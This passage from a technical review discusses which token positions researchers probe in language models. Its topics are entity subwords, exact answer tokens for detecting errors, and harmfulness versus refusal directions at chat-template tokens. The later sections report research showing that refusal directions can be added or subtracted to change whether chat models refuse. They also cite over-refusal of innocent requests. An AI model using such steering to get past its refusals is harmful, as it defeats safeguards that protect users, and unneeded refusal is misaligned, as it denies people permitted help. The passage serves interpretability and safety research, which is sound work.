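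An entity's state also depends on its context. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined prompts with a time reference and found that the subject tokens incorporate the time from the preceding text. Blocking this flow of information in the early layers made the correct prediction less likely. A researcher who wants a vector for the name alone can average over contexts. When editing facts, Meng and colleagues averaged an MLP activation over about 50 texts that began with different random tokens and ended with the same subject.

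### What disappears there

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at a name's final subword still encodes the pieces of the name. In Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained linear probes to predict the token at position t + i from the hidden state at position t, for i from −3 to 1. A probe with i = 0 predicts the current token, and one with i = −1 predicts the previous token. They trained a separate probe for each layer and offset, each on about 428,000 tokens of general text.

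At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy at identifying the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop, including earlier tokens of the same names, such as "Star" in "Star Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure. It also appeared at the end of ordinary words split into several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". They suggest that early layers replace the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name, as though the model had a second vocabulary of larger units.

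"Erasure" may be too strong a word. The probes had learned from all kinds of tokens but failed on final subwords. Those subwords may keep the same information in a different form, which a probe trained only on them might recover. A state that identifies *Star Wars* also determines how the title is spelled, even if a linear classifier cannot extract the spelling.

In either case, a probe for surface features, such as spelling or the preceding word, may do badly at the last subword of a name in the middle layers, even though that information was present a few layers earlier. It will probably do better on the embeddings, the first layers or the earlier subwords of the name. Erasure may help a probe for meaning by leaving fewer surface cues to exploit, although the probe can still learn which entity the text is about.

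Erasure is also a tendency across many names, so it is a poor guide to any single one. Feucht and colleagues built a score that rises when the tokens in a sequence become harder to read between layers 1 and 9, and falls when tokens outside the sequence become harder to read. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. It found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences it picked out were multi-token words or names, though some others were set phrases such as "gold medalists". All of these tests used English text and Llama models, and the researchers did not examine names the model would not know.

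### First, last or averaged subwords

The most detailed comparison of subword positions comes from encoders, models whose attention runs in both directions. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested nine ways to get one vector per word from two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Their probes, small networks with one hidden layer, predicted grammatical properties from the sixth of 12 layers. The largest gaps between the first and last subword were in languages with many word endings:

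| Property to predict | Model | First subword, accuracy | Last subword, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | mBERT | 33.0% | 90.7% |
| Finnish noun case | XLM-RoBERTa | 49.6% | 94.4% |
| Czech adjective gender | mBERT | 41.5% | 77.1% |
| German noun gender | XLM-RoBERTa | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| Arabic noun case | mBERT | 76.5% | 73.3% |

Arabic case was the only grammatical task in which the first subword did better than the last. Ács and colleagues suggest that modern Arabic often drops the case ending, so the preceding word, perhaps a preposition, may be the better clue. When they trained a small network to weight the subwords, it gave the last one the most weight in over 80% of words. This learned weighting was the most accurate method overall, but the difference from most of the others was not statistically significant. Plain averaging also did far better than the first subword.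 *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compared the first and last subwords in the same two encoders on a wider set of grammatical tasks, and the last was better in 98% of them.

These results support reading the last subword, but the reason differs from the one for "The Space Needle", because in an encoder the first subword can attend to the rest of the word. The last subword probably works better because it contains the Finnish case ending. That would also explain why the gap was widest in the lower layers, before attention had spread the information. In named entity recognition (finding names and sorting them by type), the first and last subwords did about equally well above the first few layers.

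In a left-to-right model, causal attention is a stronger argument against the first subword, because the state there can't include information from the rest of the name. An average over the name, which a later section compares with other pooling methods, also includes states from before the name was complete. Geva and colleagues' figures for static embeddings suggest how much averaging may lose. In GPT-2 XL, the average of a subject's embeddings had an attributes rate of 4.1%, compared with 19.3% for the best single embedding. The comparison is biased toward the single embedding, since they picked the best one afterwards, and it doesn't directly measure averages in the middle layers.

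### Two tests of the explanation

In a left-to-right model, the final subword is the first position with access to the full name, but this does not fully explain why it matters. A one-token name can still need another position, and a model that attends in both directions can still favour the final subword, even though every position has access to the full name.

Choe and colleagues tested single-token subjects with 100 prompts in four models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In all four, the causal effect increased at the relation token right after the subject. They suggest that models accumulate knowledge about a multi-token name over several positions, and that a single token provides too few, so some of this accumulation moves to the next token. Another possibility is that the model cannot identify a name as complete until it processes what follows, since "Paris" might be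 the start of "Paris Hilton". The researchers also rewrote the prompts for this test, so the wording changed along with the length of the subject.

Some movement of subject information to later tokens may be normal. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that information about the subject spread to the relation tokens before the model extracted its answer at the end of the prompt. A sweep for one-token names should therefore include the token after the name, though that token's state will also reflect the relation.

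Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran the other test. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps, and each position can attend to the whole text. The state at "Space" can therefore depend on "Needle". The researchers compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of similar size. They added a block of blanks to each prompt, read the probability of the answer at the first blank, and expressed the effect of each restoration as a share of the damage:

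normalised effect = 100 × indirect effect / total effect

In all four models, the effect in the early-to-middle layers peaked at the last subject token, but it was much weaker in the diffusion models. A model's confidence in a fact also affects the result, so Park and Jo compared facts to which the models gave similar probabilities in the clean run. The table gives the peak effect, in percent, for three of their nine probability ranges.

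| Probability of the correct answer | LLaMA (left-to-right) | LLaDA (diffusion) | Qwen (left-to-right) | Dream (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

Across all nine ranges, LLaDA reached 18% to 57% of LLaMA's effect, and Dream reached 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Dream might have inherited the pattern, because its developers started from Qwen's weights. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, and it still favoured the last subject token, so causal attention can't be the whole explanation. The diffusion models' weaker peaks do suggest that causal attention makes the information more concentrated. Park and Jo's editing experiments fit this reading. When they edited facts in the diffusion models' MLP weights, the last subject token worked best, the first subject token was still good, and positions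 after the subject were much worse.

### Knowing the entity and getting the answer right

Even if the representation at a name's final subword is rich in facts about the entity, a probe there can't use the text that follows to predict whether the model will answer correctly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may complete both with "Chicago", which is right for the first and wrong for the second. A probe at "Obama" must give both prompts the same score because they are identical up to that token.

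Cheang and colleagues call the second kind of completion an associated hallucination, a false answer that depends on a learned association with the subject. An unassociated hallucination is a false answer with little connection to the subject, such as a wrong birthplace for someone the model has learned nothing about. To tell them apart, the researchers blocked attention from the subject tokens and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. They labelled an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

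They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. One probe read the last subject token, and another read the last token of the text. For comparison, they scored each answer by the subject's popularity alone, measured in Wikipedia page views. The AUROCs are averages over five random splits of the data.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
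|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The kind of error affected detection far more than the token position did. Both probes detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. The last-token probe did somewhat better throughout, but in LLaMA its lead was about as large as the variation between splits. The subject probe also used three consecutive layers, while the last-token probe used only the final one, so the table does not isolate the effect of position.

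Popularity alone detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the subject token in LLaMA, and slightly better in Mistral. Much of what the subject probe detects may therefore be how familiar the entity is. The labels also make these errors easier to detect, since an error counts as unassociated only if the subject had limited influence on the output.

On associated errors, the subject probe was still somewhat better than popularity. In prompts that begin with the subject, the probe can only have learned which subjects tend to go with wrong answers. Other prompts put the relation first, as in "The name of the father of", so the subject's state can also reflect the question.

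A detector that reads the subject token will therefore look better on obscure entities than on famous ones. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, which the detector barely catches. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly a third of all errors.

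## Correctness at the exact answer tokens

Once the model has written its answer, a probe can read the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in the reply about Connecticut. Orgad and colleagues detected errors best at these tokens. Earlier studies mostly read the last token of the response or the prompt. Many also restricted the model to very short answers, which left few positions to choose from.

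### Finding the answer in a free response

Orgad and colleagues used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and allowed answers of any length. The ten datasets included trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic word problems (Math), film reviews to classify by sentiment, and sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two professions (Winobias). Most had 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. The researchers usually counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared before any wrong alternative, and they excluded refusals. Their logistic regression probes read the output of a layer's MLP instead of the residual stream, which made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

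A person can pick out the exact answer tokens by eye, but thousands of responses need an automatic procedure:

1. If a task has a fixed set of possible answers, simple rules find the answer in the response.
2. For an open question, the program searches the response for the reference answer.
3. If the reference answer isn't there, Mistral-7b-instruct receives the question and the response and copies out the short answer. The copy must occur word for word in the response. After five failed attempts, the researchers dropped the question.

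They then compared four tokens around the answer. The last exact answer token worked best, and the token after it did about as well. The first exact answer token and the token before it did worse. As with names, the state at the last answer token is the first that can depend on the whole answer.

### AUROC by position

The table compares the last exact answer token with three positions that need no search, for the two instruction-tuned models.

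| Model and dataset | End of question | Second-last token of response | Last token of response | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama, Math | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

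The gain was largest on arithmetic and smallest on trivia in Llama, where the last token of the response scored only 0.02 lower. Across all four models and ten datasets, the last exact answer token beat the three other positions in 35 of 40 combinations. The two ties and three losses were all in base models. The clearest loss was on natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The probe on base Mistral scored 0.84 at the answer and 0.88 at the end of the question.

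These gaps measure how easily a linear probe can read correctness, not whether the information was available. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt had only one possible response, and variation between sampled responses did not limit what a probe could read before the answer. In principle, the model's states up to and including the end of the prompt already determined the answer, but a linear probe at the end of the prompt could not predict whether that answer would be right.

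Locating the answer also helped some methods that use no probe. One baseline scores a response by the lowest raw score the model gave to any token it wrote. For Mistral-7b-instruct, restricting this baseline to the exact answer tokens raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.71 on Math, but lowered it on Winobias. In the base models, the lowest probability among the answer tokens detected TriviaQA errors about as well as the probe did (0.85 against 0.84 in Mistral, and 0.82 for both in Llama). Part of the benefit of locating the answer therefore comes from ignoring words unrelated to correctness, with or without a probe.

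### The signal along the response

When Orgad and colleagues plotted AUROC for each layer and token, they found a similar pattern in nearly all models and datasets. The signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the response went on, and peaked again at the exact answer. It rose once more towards the end but stayed below that peak. The researchers suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. The weaker signal that followed means that the probes could not read this information well from the states at words like "capital of". The model may still have had the information, since later tokens could attend to the earlier states.

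*DRIFT* (2026) instead found that AUROC rose steadily as its detector read more of the answer. The detector was trained on the question and the whole answer, then given the first 5% of the answer's tokens and progressively more. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a test with multi-step reasoning, AUROC increased at every step, by 4.9 points in total. The two results are compatible because a detector that uses everything read so far can improve even when the newest tokens are uninformative.

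In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses per question and used the probe to choose the one most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy on trivia, Winobias and Math. The gain was small where the model was already mostly right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where its responses did not favor the correct answer. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. Choosing the most frequent answer would miss a correct answer this rare, but a probe at the answer tokens might still select it.

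Errors that the model repeats are hard for probes to recognise. Probes trained to identify trivia questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Cheang and colleagues similarly found that probes detect errors poorly when a strong association with the subject produces them.

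### What the search for the answer may add

Searching for the answer creates a practical problem and may introduce bias. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) object that the search needs either the reference answer, which nobody has when a detector is in use, or a second language model, which adds computation. The procedure above used the reference answer, but it doesn't have to. Orgad and colleagues had each model extract the answers from its own responses to 1,000 trivia questions, and extraction succeeded in 95% to 99% of cases. This still requires an extra model call per response, and responses where extraction fails get no score.

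For open questions, the procedure may introduce bias because it treats right and wrong answers differently. A correct answer usually gets the boundaries of the reference answer, while Mistral sets the boundaries of a wrong one. If Mistral tended to copy a little more text, as in "New Haven, Connecticut", the last token of wrong answers would differ systematically from that of right ones, and a probe could learn the difference. The researchers did prevent a cruder form of this problem by dropping failed extractions, so that a missing answer could not indicate an error.

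This bias probably can't explain the whole gain. In natural language inference, the answer is always one of three labels, so rules can find right and wrong answers in the same way. The probe on Mistral-7b-instruct still reached 0.93 at the answer, compared with 0.87 at the best other position. But with only three labels, the probe may also have learned which label the model tends to get wrong.

Some later detectors avoid the search. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) read either the state just before the answer begins or the state at the second-last token once the model has processed the answer.

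### Transfer between tasks

The probes' performance also depended on the training task. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of the ten datasets and tested it on the others, using the layer and token that worked best for the test dataset. Most results were above 0.5, but the researchers reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which can't fall below 0.5. A probe that ranks most wrong answers above right ones therefore still scores above 0.5, though a user would need labelled examples to discover that its scores were reversed.

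The researchers then subtracted the AUROC of their strongest baseline based on raw output scores. Little transfer remained except between tasks that need similar skills, namely among the datasets that test factual recall and among those that test common-sense reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one. The results also fit a single signal mixed with task-specific cues, since training a probe on one task doesn't penalize it for using cues that work there. Either way, the same token position can be best for many tasks even if the direction to read there differs between tasks.

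### A signal from the question and a signal from the answer

The state at "Hartford" can draw on both the question and the response. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated which of the two a probe's output depends on, using four question-answering datasets and 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two Qwen3 reasoning models. GPT-4o marked the exact answer tokens under the same instructions for right and wrong answers, which avoids the uneven procedure described above. A manual check found its marking 96.6% accurate. GPT-4o also marked the exact question tokens, meaning the subject and the property asked about, such as "South Carolina" and "capital".

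The researchers first measured how strongly each attention weight affects the probe:

saliency(i, j) = |A(i, j) × ∂L/∂A(i, j)|

Here A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j, and L is the probe's loss. For attention carrying information from the exact question tokens, the saliency values formed two clusters, one near zero. This suggested that the probe's prediction depends on the question for some responses and hardly at all for others.

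To test this, they used attention knockout. For a probe at layer k, they set all attention from later tokens to the exact question tokens to zero in layers 1 to k, so that nothing after the question could take information from those tokens. If the probe's prediction flipped, they called the response question-anchored; otherwise, they called it answer-anchored. The predicted probability shifted substantially for question-anchored responses but barely moved for answer-anchored ones. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect on either group.

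That contrast is partly built in, because the researchers sorted responses by whether the verdict flipped. Two further interventions provide better evidence:

- They took responses that were correct and replaced the exact question tokens with those from another question. The verdict flipped much more often for question-anchored responses. Within each group, replacing random tokens caused fewer flips.
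- They removed the question and ran the model on the response alone. The verdict hardly changed for answer-anchored responses, but changed a lot for the others.

If a probe's verdict stays the same when the question is removed, it must depend on the response or on the probe's default. Luo and colleagues argue that the model builds a self-contained signal of truthfulness from its own answer. But they found the same patterns when the probe read the token just before the exact answer, where the model's state is computed before any of the answer appears. An unchanged verdict at that token can come only from earlier words of the response or from the probe's default. A response such as "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia" also repeats the question, so a verdict that depends on the question may seem independent of it.

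Question-anchored responses were more often correct and tended to concern better-known subjects. The researchers infer that models rely on the question when they encode the fact, and on patterns in their own answer when they don't. The correctness gap could also arise if removing the question generally pushes the probe towards "wrong". Responses it already classified as wrong would not flip, so the answer-anchored group would contain more of the errors. The test with replaced question tokens is less open to this objection because it used only correct answers.

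A second probe could predict from the unaltered hidden states which group a response belonged to, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 for the three models in the main comparison. Luo and colleagues used this to build two detectors. The first, a mixture of probes, trains one probe on each group and weights their outputs:

p = π p_Q + (1 − π) p_A

where π is the predicted probability that the response is question-anchored. The second, pathway reweighting, strengthens or weakens the attention from the exact answer tokens to the exact question tokens before the probe reads the state. The table gives AUROCs for the base Llama 3 8B model.

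| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe at the last exact answer token | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Two ordinary probes, combined in the same way | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mixture of specialised probes | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Pathway reweighting | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

All of these detectors depend on the same answer span, so a good reading position still leaves room for improvement. The mixture's advantage over two ordinary probes is modest but suggests that the groups differ in a useful way. Pathway reweighting produces a larger gain, but it also changes the state the probe receives and adds trained parameters, so its gain is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms.

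### The end of the first sentence

Wang and colleagues proposed a way to read near the answer without a reference answer or a second model. Models often answer in their first sentence and then carry on, so the researchers cut the response after that sentence and read the last remaining token. A simple program finds the cut by looking for the first full stop that is not part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or an initial. The probe therefore again reads the closing punctuation of a statement.

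Small neural-network probes were trained on five question-answering datasets, with the layer chosen by validation loss. Probing at the end of the first sentence instead of the last token of the whole response raised the average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 0.846 to 0.866 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The gain was larger for Llama mainly because it often continued to the 30-token limit, repeating itself or drifting to other subjects. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so the two positions were often close together or the same.

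When a model rambles, some of the exact answer's lead over the last token in the earlier comparison arises because the last token is a poor place to probe. Rambling can't explain the lead over the end of the question, which comes before any rambling. Wang and colleagues compared the end of the first sentence only with the end of the response, so their experiment does not show how much accuracy a probe loses by reading the end of the first sentence instead of the exact answer tokens.

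The shortcut also depends on the prompt, which here asked for an answer "as briefly as possible". A model that reasons before answering would rarely state its answer in the first sentence. Even with this prompt, the first sentence sometimes gave a different answer from the rest of the response. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then said that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes. A probe at the end of the first sentence would be judging the "No", which the model later reversed.

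### Before and after the answer, on the same responses

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, compared probes at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. The study was about Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages in English, Hindi and Hinglish, with instructions to give only a short answer. Singh then ran each model once over the prompt and its answer and saved the states at both tokens, so the two probes judged the same responses. The AUROCs are for the best layer at each position.

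| Model | Language | Share of answers labelled correct | Prompt-final token | Last answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | English | 86.4% | 0.769 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3.1 | Hindi | 24.2% | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3.1 | Hinglish | 24.4% | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| Mistral | English | 60.9% | 0.755 | 0.894 |
| Mistral | Hindi | under 1% | 0.947 | 0.990 |
| Mistral | Hinglish | under 1% | 0.893 | 0.977 |
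| Qwen2.5 | English | 81.5% | 0.771 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5 | Hindi | 3.3% | 0.968 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5 | Hinglish | 5.9% | 0.962 | 0.981 |

The last answer token did better in all nine cases, by 0.04 to 0.14 AUROC in English. The English results are the most reliable, because in the other languages the numbers of correct and incorrect answers were often extremely unbalanced. Mistral, for instance, answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions correctly, which makes its AUROC imprecise. Because the answers were meant to be short, their last token was probably often an exact answer token or next to one, and Singh didn't need to search for the last token.

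The labels may have favoured the later position. Singh counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap F1 score against the reference was at least 0.5. This score penalises extra words, so if the reference is "Hartford", the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores about 0.3 and counts as wrong. A probe at the end of the answer can detect the answer's length, while a probe at the end of the prompt can only predict it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect length rather than correctness.

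The last answer token also did better than the prompt-final token when Singh trained probes on one language and tested them on Hinglish. Probes trained on English had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 at the last answer token and 0.88 to 0.92 at the prompt-final token. For probes trained on Hindi, the ranges were 0.96 to 0.99 and 0.94 to 0.95. These probes transferred much better than those of Orgad and colleagues, but Singh changed only the language, not the task. The Hindi probes had also already trained on versions of the test questions, because Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some words in the Hindi ones with English translations.

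## Harmfulness at the end of the instruction, refusal at the chat template

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers usually look for the refusal at the post-instruction tokens, the fixed template tokens between the user's text and the reply. Any information about the request in these tokens' hidden states must have arrived through attention, as with a closing full stop. The model generates the first word of its reply, often the "I" of "I cannot", from the last of these tokens.

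A chat model normally refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so a probe that distinguishes these requests may be detecting either the harm in the request or the coming refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones they refused. They found that harmfulness dominates the hidden state at the instruction-final token, the last token of the user's text, while refusal dominates at the prompt-final token, a few template tokens later.

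### Choosing a template token by its effect

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. From the directions for every post-instruction token and layer, they chose one per model by its effect on the model's behaviour, not by how well it separated harmful from harmless requests:

1. They measured how much each direction changed the model's tendency to refuse 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation instructions. To save time, they estimated this from the probability of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "I", instead of generating whole replies.
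2. They discarded directions that did not induce refusal when added to harmless instructions, and directions that changed the model's other predictions too much.
3. They discarded the last fifth of the layers. A direction there might stand for the word "I" and not for anything more general.
4. From the rest, they kept the direction with the largest effect on harmful instructions.

The selected direction came from the prompt-final token in nine of the 13 models. In the smaller Gemma model, it came from the token before that, the role name "model". In the smaller Yi model and both Llama 3 models, it came from the fifth token from the end, which in their templates is the marker that closes the user's turn. The prompt-final token is a reasonable default, but a search limited to it would have missed the selected direction in four models. The search covered only template tokens, so it did not test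 whether the end of the user's text would have done better.

Later studies often use the last token of the prompt without repeating the search. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, takes the refusal direction from the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, at three layers set by the model's depth. Both studies compare harmful requests with harmless ones, and chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. The resulting direction changes how often a model refuses, but it could work either by making the request seem harmful or by triggering a refusal directly.

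### Four groups of requests

To tell these possibilities apart, Zhao and colleagues sorted requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the groups are the usual ones, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. In the other two, harmfulness and refusal don't match. The harmless requests that a model refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" (a strangle is an options trading strategy). The harmful requests that a model accepted came partly from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 classes of harmful request.

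The researchers used the two usual groups to compute two cluster centres at each layer and token. If c_H is the mean state of the refused harmful requests and c_L the mean state of the accepted harmless ones, the score of a new state h is

s(h) = cos(h, c_H) − cos(h, c_L)

where cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. A positive score puts the request nearer to the refused harmful requests. Written out, the score is a linear probe without a bias term, applied to a state scaled to unit length:

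s(h) = (h / ‖h‖) · (c_H / ‖c_H‖ − c_L / ‖c_L‖)

The usual groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so testing which one the states cluster by requires the mismatched groups. An accepted harmful request should lie near the refused harmful ones if the states cluster by harmfulness, and near the accepted harmless ones if they cluster by refusal. The table shows which cluster each mismatched group was closer to, based on its average score.

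| Group | Nearer centre at the instruction-final token | Nearer centre at the prompt-final token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Both groups moved from one cluster to the other between the two tokens. At the instruction-final token, the states clustered by harmfulness across the layers of all three models. At the prompt-final token, they clustered by refusal, from the early layers onwards in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

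Zhao and colleagues then applied the score to every token from two before the end of the instruction to the end of the prompt, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The instruction-final token was the only one where the score put both mismatched groups on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models. This shows where harmfulness outweighs refusal in the overall position of the states. The score has fixed centres and cannot be trained to ignore refusal, so the result does not rule out reading harmfulness at the template tokens. A probe trained on all four groups at the prompt-final token might still recover it.

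The choice of datasets may have made the reversal look cleaner than it is. The centre for accepted harmless requests was computed partly from other XSTest questions, which shared a format with the refused harmless requests. Because the instruction-final token varies between requests, similar endings alone could bring the states closer together at that position. For the accepted harmful group, the researchers searched for examples separately at each position and needed Sorry-Bench mainly for the prompt-final token, so the two entries in that row may describe partly different requests.

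Another analysis, in Llama 2, avoids the second problem by scoring the same request at both tokens and averaging each score over all layers. At the instruction-final token, harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative scores, while many harmful requests that it accepted still had positive scores. The two scores usually rose and fell together in the ordinary groups, as expected if the model's refusals normally depend on harmfulness.

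### A question that reverses the answer

Clusters show what the states have in common, but not whether the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues therefore steered the models with two difference-in-means directions, a harmfulness direction from the instruction-final token and a refusal direction from the prompt-final token. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse, in up to 94% of cases with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

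In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions averaged only about 0.1, whereas the states of held-out refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction. But a low cosine is weak evidence for two separate concepts when the directions come from different tokens. Poulis and colleagues found almost orthogonal truth directions at the end of a statement and after the word "Answer", though both separated true statements from false ones.

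Ordinary steering also can't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because the model will refuse whether steering makes it represent the request as harmful or pushes it directly towards refusing. To separate these two causes, Zhao and colleagues added a question after the request, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and had the model reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about how to kill the lights in a room, the right reply is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Steering should therefore change the reply to "Certainly" if it makes the model represent the request as harmful, but leave it as "No" if it only promotes refusal.

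| Direction added to a harmless request | Effect on an ordinary prompt | Effect with the added question |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model usually complies | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Refusals increase | Replies shift to "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refusals increase | Replies mostly remain "No" |

The researchers found this pattern in Qwen2 and Llama 3, and with other wordings of the question. Harmful requests gave matching results. The correct reply for these was "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed it to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. For harmless requests, however, subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly". This is consistent with the refusal direction affecting whether the model uses words of refusal, whatever the question means.

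The experiment is stronger evidence than the clusters because it involves changing the states and observing the effect, so a shared format or dataset is not enough to explain the result. It also distinguishes between the two explanations, because a direction that only triggered refusals could not also produce "Certainly". The harmfulness direction must therefore influence something closer to the model's assessment of the request.

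The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because adding it to the earlier tokens alone had almost no effect. A vector added at the template tokens can influence the first word of the reply very directly, so the opposite results may partly reflect where the researchers intervened. When they added both directions before the question in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction changed the replies and the refusal direction did almost nothing, so the effects at matched tokens are different but not opposite.

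The position sweep also supports the choice of token. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction between harmful and harmless requests at each token near the end of the prompt and added each direction before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the instruction-final token changed the replies most.

### Detecting the requests a model gets wrong

If the state at the instruction-final token reflects harmfulness even when the model's behaviour does not, a detector could use it to catch the model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, called Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It averages the score s over all layers and flags the request if the average is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of requests each detector classified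 correctly. The test requests differ between rows because each model refuses and accepts different ones.

| Model | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 84.4 | 100.0 | 45.5 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 | 50.0 | 78.5 | 37.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 | 50.0 | 91.6 | 59.4 | 54.6 |

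Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in five of the six comparisons and used no second model. The exception was Qwen2, where it caught fewer of the accepted harmful requests. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, it missed more than 40% of these requests because their average scores at the instruction-final token were on the harmless side. A group's average can therefore lie near the harmful centre even when many of the requests in it do not.

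The detector may have missed those requests because the model did not represent them as harmful, which could also be why the model accepted them. Or the model may have represented their harmfulness in a way that the detector's centres did not capture, even though Zhao and colleagues included some refused Sorry-Bench requests among the examples for the harmful centre.

A comparison of risk categories gives some support to the second explanation. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of only 0.6 with the directions for other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average cosine of 0.89 with its counterparts. The researchers then used different harmfulness directions to change Qwen2's assessment of requests about hate, harassment and violence:

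| Category the direction came from | Share of harmful requests for which the model replied "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

So no single harmfulness direction at the instruction-final token works equally well for every request. Some of this variation may come from topic, since a direction from violent requests to harmless ones also captures how their topics differ. The template tokens seem to keep less of this detail, perhaps because the model can refuse requests from different categories in similar words.

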